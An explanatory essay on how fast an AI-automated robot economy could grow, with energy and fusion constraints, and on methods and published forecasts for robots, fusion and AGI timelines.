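The cost of robots has surprisingly little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot works every hour of the year and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. That is optimistic. McKinsey's Ani Kelkar estimates that a current robot is only a fifth of the cost of putting it to work, and at that ratio it would take about 30 weeks to pay for itself. Even when Binder assumes that robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in about 18 months.

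The allowance for leaving fossil fuels looks too small. Binder separately calculated that an economy running on solar panels and batteries would take about 18 months to double, before counting construction delays. He included only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a commenter on the series that this is not enough.

All of these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output but would make up 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In another part of the series, he calculates how quickly the United States could change its mix after full automation if people kept consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metals would double within months. Electricity would grow most slowly, because the country already makes so much of it and power plants are expensive. It would take about four years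 to double and about two more to double again.

The number of robots would reach tens of millions within the first few years. Binder says this is broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimate, although he assumes that machines can do every job, whereas Denain and Rivière assume that people do the building. His basic model also assumes that new factories start producing at once, so the comparison has to allow for the delay before the first robot factories open.

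Binder's other adjustments make growth faster. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. Growth this fast would also make it worthwhile to build cheap machines that wear out quickly and to go back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed less machinery than a modern one but many more workers, which would be an advantage if labour were nearly free. With changes like these, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He is more confident about removing the offices than about the other changes, some of which rest on rough guesses about how flimsy a machine can be.

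### How energy limits growth

A growing economy needs energy to build the equipment that supplies its energy. The *energy payback time* is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. In Binder's example, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. A hundred such panels produce 1,000 MJ a day, enough to make ten more. Even if making panels required nothing but energy, their number could not grow by more than about 10% a day, or double in less than about a week.

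Real panels take far longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them. One commenter in the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* cites a review that found this takes one to four years, depending on the type of panel. An economy that ran only on such panels would take at least about eight months to double with the best type, or nearly three years with the worst. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one year is therefore close to the limit for today's solar technology.

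Another commenter replied that this limit is not permanent, since some plants double within days on sunlight alone. Binder tested the idea by working out from known physics what a future technology could do, a method called exploratory engineering. He designed a solar power system that has to last only one year, with thin plastic film rolled out on the ground and batteries made mostly from iron ore. With a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. After he added the energy to build the factories and the delays in moving materials, the system could double in ten days to a month. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale yet, so it is better evidence of what physics allows than of what people could build in the 2030s.

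Large power plants have a different problem, which is the wait. If *a* is the growth rate with instant construction and *T* is the delay between paying for a plant and using it, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT)

A hypothetical power industry might grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, doubling in ten months, if new plants appeared instantly. With a five-year delay, its growth rate would fall to about 0.24 a year and its doubling time would rise to nearly three years. Even if the industry then became ten times as productive, it would still take about 15 months to double.

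Suppose the first successful fusion plant produces 500 megawatts. Supplying a tenth of the world's present electricity would take about 700 such plants, or between nine and ten doublings. At three years per doubling, that is nearly 30 years. Countries could shorten this by ordering dozens of copies of a proven design at once, since the rest of the economy could supply the steel and the money. Solar panels don't face this delay, which is one reason Binder based his design on them.

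### Would growth this fast really happen?

Governments could forbid or slow the growth of robots, factories and power supply. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, accepts that regulation will delay robots but doubts that it will stop them. He thinks some country would allow them, because doing so would soon make it far richer than its neighbours. In Forethought's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he adds that competition makes it hard for countries to hold back.

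There is some historical support for this. In a 2023 review of the arguments for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave the example of England, which banned the export of machinery but failed to keep its industrial technology at home, according to Discover Magazine's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy*. Even so, they put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth as high as one in three. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since many rich countries built few plants for decades while others kept building.

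Politics is already affecting trade in robots. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and their parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô. China made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of that year.

Weak demand might also limit growth. A commenter on Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder replied that giving everybody the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But if output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in less than four years. After that, growth would need another purpose, such as an arms race, which other commenters thought could absorb any amount of production.

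Raw materials are a more practical worry. In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one critic wrote that a mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible plan, then nearly two years for planning and permits, and another 2.6 years to build. A reply defending the essay argued that robots could work on many mines at once. If the number of robots doubled every year and a mine took three years, eight times as many mines could open in each three-year period as in the one before. This addresses the time needed to build mines but not the time needed to find ore, so growth would depend at first on deposits that geologists already know about.

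Binder thinks the cost of minerals is a minor issue because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper and similar metals needed two to three times as much equipment to extract, growth would hardly slow. But he expects oil to run short, since growing the economy fourfold would use up most of what is left. When a commenter raised computer chips as another possible obstacle, Binder doubted that they would hold growth back but said he had not looked into it in detail.

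Investors might also reinvest less than these estimates require. Davidson and Hadshar assume that everything robots and factories make goes into building more of them. According to one reply in their discussion, if the economy kept reinvesting only 20% of output, as it does now, each doubling would take five times as long. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

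None of these calculations gives the probability that such growth will happen. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder wrote that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, by Erdil and Besiroglu, calls the standard economic argument for accelerating growth strong but not conclusive, because growth may depend on things that the models leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth by the end of the century was about as likely as not.

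Binder largely accepts the distinction. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that machines will never do all the work, and that these economists may be right. So the main question is how much of the work robots will learn to do. In late 2026 they could seldom load a dishwasher. Binder argues that a few missing skills would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By the same arithmetic, if people still had to do one task in four, production could grow only fourfold, or two doublings.

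## How do people forecast when a physical capability will arrive?

Forecasters ask experts, collect bets, extend trends, look at similar past cases, multiply the probabilities of separate steps, or work out from physics what somebody could build. None of these methods gives a reliable date for a fusion plant or a general-purpose robot. The most useful are those with explicit assumptions, because readers can change one and see how far the date moves.

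### Asking experts

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Among other things, they asked when AI would be able to do 39 tasks, including folding laundry and wiring a new house. Each respondent considered four tasks and gave three estimates for each, such as the years by which the chance of AI doing the task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves.

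AI researchers know how fast AI is improving, but few know how long it takes to build a robot factory or pass a safety inspection. Grace and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking only about feasibility, which they defined as whether one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do a task within a year of trying. The 17-year estimate for house wiring is therefore for a demonstration, and a builder who wants to hire a robot electrician should expect to wait longer.

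Small changes in wording moved the answers by many years. Some respondents named the year by which a capability would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given year. When asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group gave a median of 17 years and the second group 34 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result from a 2019 survey, where people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

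Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the forecasts even more. The median date for machines to outdo people at every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that respondents asked about occupations had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Another is that the word "occupation" made people think of physical work. If so, the later date is a better guide to what AI researchers think about robots.

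The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly surveys the same group of AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. Many questions about AI have no clear-cut answer, so panelists often predict what the panel itself will say later. In the spring 2026 round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), artificial general intelligence (AGI) would count as having arrived once more than half the panel agreed that it had.

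Such answers are easy to misread. The institute originally reported one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" description. The institute corrected its report after a critic complained, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), describes an earlier survey in which different wording changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000.

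The median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so even a correct forecast would not show when robots will be able to do physical work.

### Prediction sites

Sites such as Metaculus let anybody make forecasts and then score them. A common scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the square of their error, so they do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Somebody who gives an event a 70% chance loses 0.09 points if it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 if it does not. If she believes 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 points. Saying 90% instead would raise it to 0.25.

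In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecasting sites react faster than annual surveys and do well on precise, short-term questions. Long-term questions are harder, especially on sites where people bet money. Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 50% chance of commercial fusion power by 2040, and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in 14 years is worth about 58 cents to her today, so a contract that pays a dollar in 2040 if fusion has arrived is worth about 29 cents. A contract that pays a dollar if it hasn't is worth the same. She has no reason to bet against any market price between 29 and 71 cents, so a badly wrong price could last for years.

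Forecasting sites also need questions that somebody can settle. Sarma and colleagues argue that this makes the targets narrower and easier to reach, so the forecast dates are earlier. Metaculus forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks would cost less than $20,000 by 2030. The factors the site lists as raising the chance include that many robots already cost less than that and that the rules for settling the question are unclear. Part of the 74% may therefore reflect the chance that a lenient judge will accept a fairly poor robot.

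### Extending a trend

The best-known trend for manufactured goods is *Wright's law*, which the engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the cost falls by a fixed share, called the *experience rate*:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − experience rate)^n

If a robot's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a robot that costs $100,000 today would cost $30,000 after about 5.4 doublings. That would take less than three years if cumulative production doubled every six months, but about 16 years if it doubled every three years. Wright's law therefore gives a date only when combined with a forecast of production. It also doesn't predict whether the robot will be able to load a dishwasher.

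A simpler rule assumes that cost falls by a fixed share each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared the two rules on past data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. This makes sense because when production grows steadily, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, so both rules give the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when production surges, as it would in a robot boom, but there are few past surges to test them on.

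Fusion has no trend to extend, because nobody has built a commercial plant. Tang et al., at ETH Zurich, instead estimated an experience rate from features of the technology. Fusion plants will be large and extremely complex, and developers will have to adapt many of them to their sites or customers. Other technologies with these features have had experience rates of 2 to 8%, whereas fusion studies usually assume 8 to 20%. In *Too cheap to meter*, Bohnlein, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that projected costs for mature fusion plants imply rates above 30%, which they consider optimistic.

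These differences become enormous after ten doublings, which would take the world from one plant to about a thousand:

| Experience rate | Cost of the thousandth plant if the first costs $10 billion |
|---|---|
| 2% | $8.2 billion |
| 8% | $4.3 billion |
| 20% | $1.1 billion |
| 30% | $0.3 billion |

At the low rates, fusion might work and still struggle to compete with renewable energy, according to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*. A forecast could then be right about the first plant but wrong by decades about widespread use.

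Forecasters also extend trends in AI itself, such as the computing power used in training or the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. Sarma and colleagues point out that this method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and that developers may train their models to do well on the tests forecasters use. Progress on software may also not carry over to physical work, since an AI that can handle longer programming tasks may be no better at picking up a cup.

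### Comparing with past projects

A forecaster can also set aside the details of a project and look at how similar projects, called the *reference class*, turned out. The researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has applied this method to large engineering projects, using records of thousands of them. In his data, nuclear power plants cost on average more than twice their budgets, while solar farms cost about 1% more than planned. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, while a nuclear plant is closer to a one-off.

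The same method works for schedules. Suppose half of comparable plants took at least 1.6 times as long as planned, and one in ten took at least three times as long. (These figures are invented.) A fusion plant promised in five years would then have an even chance of taking eight years or more, and a 10% chance of taking 15 or more.

The hard part is choosing the reference class. A sceptic can compare fusion plants with nuclear plants, while an optimist can compare fusion designs made of small, repeated modules with solar farms. People call this *reference class tennis* because each side can keep returning a class that suits its argument. Epoch AI makes this criticism of comparing robot factories with fruit flies. Fruit flies show that physical things can double within days, but that may not be relevant to factories. Denain and Rivière use wartime tanks and drones, which are a better match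 for robots, but they had only a handful of cases.

Past predictions about the same technology can form a reference class too. Claudia Kemfert of DIW Berlin says that people have promised fusion "in a few decades" for 70 years. This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but a weak reason to think that fusion will never come. The Riemann hypothesis stood unproved for 167 years, until a mathematician working with Claude proved it in November 2026. Whether AI will change fusion research as much as it changed mathematics is still unknown, and forecasters can't learn this from predictions made before such AI existed.

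### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster with no good reference class can divide the problem into steps. Suppose she wants the chance that AI leads to a working fusion plant by the end of 2040, and makes three guesses:

- There is a 50% chance that AI able to do the work of a fusion design team exists by the end of 2032.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that it produces a working design within three years.
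- If it does that too, there is a 50% chance that somebody builds the plant within five more years.

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15

So the chance of a plant by this route is 15%. Anyone who disagrees can see which guess to change. But the method can mislead in several ways.

**The steps depend on one another.** The 60% and 50% must be the chances *given* that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the forecaster instead used her overall chance for each step, and she thinks AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the three chances are 80%, 90% and 80%, and if it is slow, they are 20%, 30% and 20%. These average to 50%, 60% and 50%, but the chance that all three steps succeed is 57.6% in the fast case and 1.2% in the slow one, which averages 29%. Multiplying the overall chances would give 15%, about half the correct answer.

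The 15% covers only cases in which every step meets its own deadline. It leaves out cases in which the AI arrives early and the builders use the extra time to finish a plant that would otherwise be late. If half of the 50% chance falls before the end of 2029, and a plant has an 80% chance of being finished within eight years, the total is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 20%.

Human engineers might also build a fusion plant without this AI, so a utility that wants to know when it can buy fusion power needs the chance that either route succeeds. If the human engineers had a 20% chance by 2040, the AI route had the original 15%, and the two were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a problem such as weak wall materials would delay both routes.

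Both traps matter more when there are many steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including 60% for cheap, good robots and 46% for a huge expansion of chip and power production, and got 0.4%. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. For example, ten steps at 80% each give only 11%.

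They defend the result by saying their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they expect a world close to having such AI to build power plants much faster than today, but also to face a higher risk of war. One step, that AI learns faster than people, still looks unnecessary, because an AI that learned a trade at human speed could then be copied. They give that step a 40% chance, so removing it raises the answer only to 1%, and a critic would have to dispute several of their numbers to reach a very different conclusion.

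The median time for a project can be longer than the sum of the median times for its steps. Suppose a project has three independent steps, done one after another, and each has a 60% chance of taking four years and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is four years, and the three medians add up to 12. But the project takes 12 years only if all three steps take four years, and the chance of that is 0.6³, or 22%. The median for the project is 18 years.

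Auditors know this error well from cost estimates. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a programme to buy 32 drones. Adding up the most likely cost of each part gives $2.47 billion, but a simulation gives only about a 15% chance that the programme will cost that little, and its median is $2.61 billion. The total is likely to be higher because costs can rise further than they can fall. The software for each drone, for example, will most likely cost $35.5 million, but might cost $3 million less or $17 million more.

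Correlated delays widen the range of outcomes. If the three steps in the example always went well or badly together, the project would have a 60% chance of taking 12 years and a 40% chance of taking 30. If the steps were independent, the chance of taking 30 years would be only 6%. In a variation on the drone example, GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* reports that linking the costs of related parts hardly changed the median but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million. Correlation therefore matters more to planners who need to be fairly sure of a date than to those who only want the median.

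Adding detail to a forecast can make it understate uncertainty even more. If a forecaster divides a project into 100 similar parts and treats them as independent, the total's percentage uncertainty comes out at a tenth of each part's. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* warns that large, complex projects have a much wider range of costs, with more room for overruns, than such breakdowns suggest.

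Careful forecasters estimate a range for each step and combine the ranges by computer. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in *Timelines Forecast* (2025) for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They listed the gaps between the AI of the time and that goal, such as handling very large programs and working without feedback, and estimated a range of months for closing each one. They also added a gap for problems they had not thought of. A computer then drew a time for each gap at random, with long times tending to occur together.

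Even so, they later found a mistake in their code that had shifted the median by about nine months. A month after publication, Lifland made changes that moved his median from 2028 to 2030. Programming has more data than fusion, so a similar model of fusion would rest on much rougher guesses.

### Starting from the physics

Exploratory engineering starts from known physics, as Binder's solar design did. One of Epoch AI's examples is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid fuels could take a rocket to space. His equation relates a rocket's gain in speed to the speed of its exhaust and to its mass with and without fuel:

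gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one, which is difficult but possible. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre per second, so the fuelled rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much as the empty one.

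Epoch AI's other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communications satellites about 19 years before they worked. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes one day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same place. Clarke realized that three such satellites could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world.

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed combining this method with explicit assumptions about AI. The procedure has three steps:

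1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI can do, how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

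For fusion, the first step might be to specify a plant that supplies 500 megawatts for a year with few interruptions. Suppose a million AI engineers could finish the design in six months, testing wall materials takes five years, and human crews then need six years to build the plant. The total is 11.5 years, or 8.5 if the AIs also had robots that halved the construction time. A second million engineers could save at most six months. These numbers are invented, but they show how the date can depend much more on materials tests and robots than on extra AI engineers.

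The first of three objections Epoch AI considers is that people have already done this. Epoch AI replies that most studies of advanced AI estimate economic growth, from which we may learn little about a particular technology, and that most exploratory engineering leaves AI out. For instance, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a 1980s probe design and a method for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could launch a project to colonize the reachable universe within decades, but they did not ask how much sooner a large number of AIs could do it. The only public example of the full method Epoch AI could find was Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system.

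Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such work to be useful. Epoch AI responds by citing the successes of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, but admits that it chose those cases to make its point and that the failures might look much worse. Two successes out of an unknown number of attempts are weak evidence of how often the method works. Epoch AI's better reply is that the task is easier than predicting a date, because it only requires a plausible way to build something with enough resources. For the same reason, the method's main limit is that it can't provide a date. Nobody could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict that a rocket would reach space in 1944.

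The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests modelling a weaker AI instead. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. This reasoning is sound, but if the weaker AIs would fail, the smarter ones might still succeed. The exercise would then at least show which abilities the smarter ones would need.

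### Vague targets and uneven AI

Any of these methods can go wrong if the target is vague. "Net energy" from fusion, for example, may or may not count everything the plant uses. According to the commentary site Resilience, some news outlets reported that a laboratory had produced more energy than it consumed, although the calculation left out most of the equipment. The same experiment could therefore count for or against a forecast of "net energy by 2030". Similarly, Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages.

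A harder problem is that AI's abilities are uneven. In robot tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra reasoned well but struggled with precise movements. A forecast that starts with "the AI exists by 2032" therefore needs to say which abilities that AI must have. An AI might be able to design a fusion plant years before it could direct the robots that build one. A single date for "human-level AI" would then be too late for the design work and too early for the construction.

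## What do forecasters expect, and how far do they disagree?

Forecasters disagree by ten years or more about when capable household robots will arrive, and by half a century about when fusion will matter to the electricity supply. People who sell these machines mostly give the earliest dates. Part of the disagreement is about how much AI can do in the physical world, but the forecasts also differ because they cover different events and were made at different times. Most published forecasts date from before September 2026, so they do not reflect GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots.

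### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most regular survey, the three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a membership of 339 experts, who answer new questions about once a month. Members of the public also take part, as do *superforecasters*, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, surveyed 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute chose them for their knowledge of AI and its effects, so few are likely to know how long it takes to test the wall of a fusion reactor.

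Because a fixed panel surveys the same people each time, a change in its average reflects people changing their minds. Sarma and colleagues think this may help separate real updates from noise. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The panel's views changed only slightly in those nine months. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters moved by no more than a point.

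The panel's best-known forecast, a 2050 median for AGI, covers only desk work, though one of the panel's 2026 rounds covered robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives a 25% chance that such AI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. After including the one-in-five chance that it does not, the overall chances are about 20% and 60%.

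AI may be able to do some physical tasks before it can do every desk job. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before the panel's median for AGI. The wiring date is probably earlier because a laboratory needs to wire only one house to meet that milestone, while AGI must beat skilled people in every desk job.

### A share mistaken for a probability

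In its first round, the institute described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops cancer cures by itself. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match. On average, the experts predicted 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid". The institute at first reported the 23% figure as a probability.

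A politician whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Similarly, a prediction that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is compatible with anything from a zero to a 46% chance that at least half will. A panelist who is sure that exactly 23% will choose it, because people always read the same events differently, sees no chance that half will. Another panelist who sees a 46% chance that exactly half will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to, also predicts 23% on average.

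The institute corrected the wording in December 2025, in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its public announcement. One of the report's writers defended the question itself, arguing that the institute can score people on how well they predict the panel's answer, even when no instrument can measure "rapid progress".

Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest choice, because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. That objection is weaker now, since a Figure robot could load a dishwasher by February 2026. But a capability counts in the scenario only if the computing costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time. The best language model exceeds that limit on hard robot tasks, at roughly $12 for a three-minute attempt.

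### Medicine and growth

In the 2025 science round, the median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The most optimistic quarter of the experts predicted 50% or more and the least optimistic quarter 10% or less.

For AI-discovered drugs to reach the median forecast of 25% of sales, roughly 120 of them would have to enter human testing each year, starting by about 2033. US regulators approve about 50 new drugs a year, so if AI-discovered drugs sell as well as others, a quarter of sales means about 12 approvals a year. Only about one drug in ten gets through human testing, which takes about seven years. In March 2026 only about 129 AI-enabled drugs were in human testing altogether, so the number entering each year would have to rise sharply within a few years. Even the pessimists' 10%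 would take about 50 new candidates a year.

In summer 2026 the institute asked the panel about health and growth in 2050 and 2100, depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, were:

| | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
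|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million a year | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Americans gained about 13 years of life expectancy between 1946 and 2023. The rapid forecast is a gain of 16 years over the next 77, only about a quarter faster, and the slow forecast is half the historical pace. Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that human lifespans might double. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Their doubts were about getting treatments to patients, while Amodei's essay is mostly about inventing them.

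If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. These economies have grown about 2% a year for two decades. Emerging economies would grow about 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Other surveys give similar results. In one from March 2026, experts predicted that US growth would rise to about 4% a year if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks.

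An economy growing 5% a year doubles in 14 years, while Damon Binder's robot economy doubles in one or two. Both forecasts assume very capable AI, but Binder assumes that machines can do all the work. Some panelists may doubt that even rapid progress by 2030 would lead to this, or may expect governments and firms to stop factories from multiplying so fast.

The panel has also forecast the deployment of driverless cars, a physical technology that already works. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the public expected 12%. Deployment depends on building the cars and getting permission to run them, as well as on the software.

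### Robots on forecasting sites

Metaculus forecasters are more optimistic. On July 21, 2026, the combined forecast of 112 people was a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be commercially available for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). In December 2025, the site's forecasters expected a household robot that can do various chores in mid-2032. The dates are compatible, because a robot that learns to stack cups from a video may still fail in most kitchens.

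Metaculus' main question about general AI, unlike LEAP's, includes a physical task. The system must be able to direct a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. In late 2025 forecasters expected such a system in the early 2030s, well before the LEAP median of 2050. Much of this gap of nearly twenty years comes from the definitions, since a system could pass Metaculus' short list of tests and still fall short of skilled professionals in many occupations.

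Forecasters also disagree about how working robots will affect jobs. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* collects predictions of how many people will do such jobs in 2027, 2030 and 2035. One professional forecaster calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, expensive and clumsy, but thinks their eventual potential is almost unlimited. Another expects effects on jobs soon. A third, Yann Riviere, points out that replacing seven million workers would take a great many robots. Even if each robot worked around the clock and did three people's jobs, it would take 2.3 million, about as many as the world would make in a year in the cautious version of Denain and Rivière's surge scenario for 2030.

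### The fastest scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. A rush to build robots follows. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-writers reason that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the story, output is on course for a million a month by mid-2028, including vehicles and assembly-line machines. In one of the two endings, robots are common by 2029 and fusion power exists.

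A million a month is 12 million a year, slightly more than the highest output that Denain and Rivière considered plausible by the end of 2030. The scenario is therefore about two years faster than their fairly optimistic study of factories and parts, although the scenario's count includes machines that are easier to make than humanoids. Its fusion date is harder to defend because it allows a year or two after superintelligence to design a plant, test its materials and build it. To meet that date, the AI would have to find a way around most of the physical tests.

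Kokotajlo and Lifland considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. The robots in their scenario come after AI that outperforms the best human programmers, so a delay in the software would also delay the robots.

### How many humanoids banks expect

Investment banks forecast how many robots there will be, which requires them to guess about skill, price and demand together. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection of about one billion humanoids worldwide by 2050. The bank's more detailed projection for the United States is 40,000 in 2030, 1.4 million in 2036, 8.4 million in 2040 and 62.7 million in 2050. Only about 2% of the 2050 total would exist by 2036, and more than half would arrive after 2044. A city that planned its care homes around the 2050 figure would find few robots available in the 2030s.

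Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 3 billion robots by 2060. Even if no robots wore out, going from Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1 billion in 2050 to 3 billion in 2060 would take 200 million new robots a year, about twice the number of motor vehicles the world makes now. Bank of America names technology, regulation and cost as obstacles, and a forecast that far ahead depends mostly on how long growth is assumed to continue.

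Nearer-term forecasts for humanoid robots have risen quickly. Goldman Sachs now expects about 6.5 million humanoids by 2035, up from the 1.4 million it expected in early 2024, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*. Grand View Research raised its estimate of the 2030 market from $4 billion to an implied $15 billion, by TechCentral's calculation in *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming*. Part of that increase comes from a change of method. Wheeled robots had the largest market share in the earlier edition and two-legged robots had the largest in the new one, so the two estimates partly cover different machines.

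The banks also disagree about 2030. J.P. Morgan expects the US to produce seven to ten times as many humanoids that year as Morgan Stanley expected to be in use there. Exports could explain only some of that gap. Morgan Stanley published its figures in early 2025, when humanoids were more expensive and much less capable.

### What robot makers and roboticists say

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's Optimus robots would do "simple tasks" in factories by the end of the year, and that Tesla would probably sell humanoids to the public by the end of 2027, TechCentral reports. He also expects robots to outnumber people one day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in June 2025 that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Neither man specified how reliable the robots would be. By a loose standard such robots already exist, since Amazon's were stowing items in warehouses.

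In August 2026, before Astra's release, Wang Xingxing of Unitree, which makes robot bodies, said that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development was slow, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). That autumn he suggested that GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence in 2027. He did not quite contradict himself, because the August forecast was conditional, but his emphasis changed so much in a few weeks that he probably has a very wide range of dates in mind.

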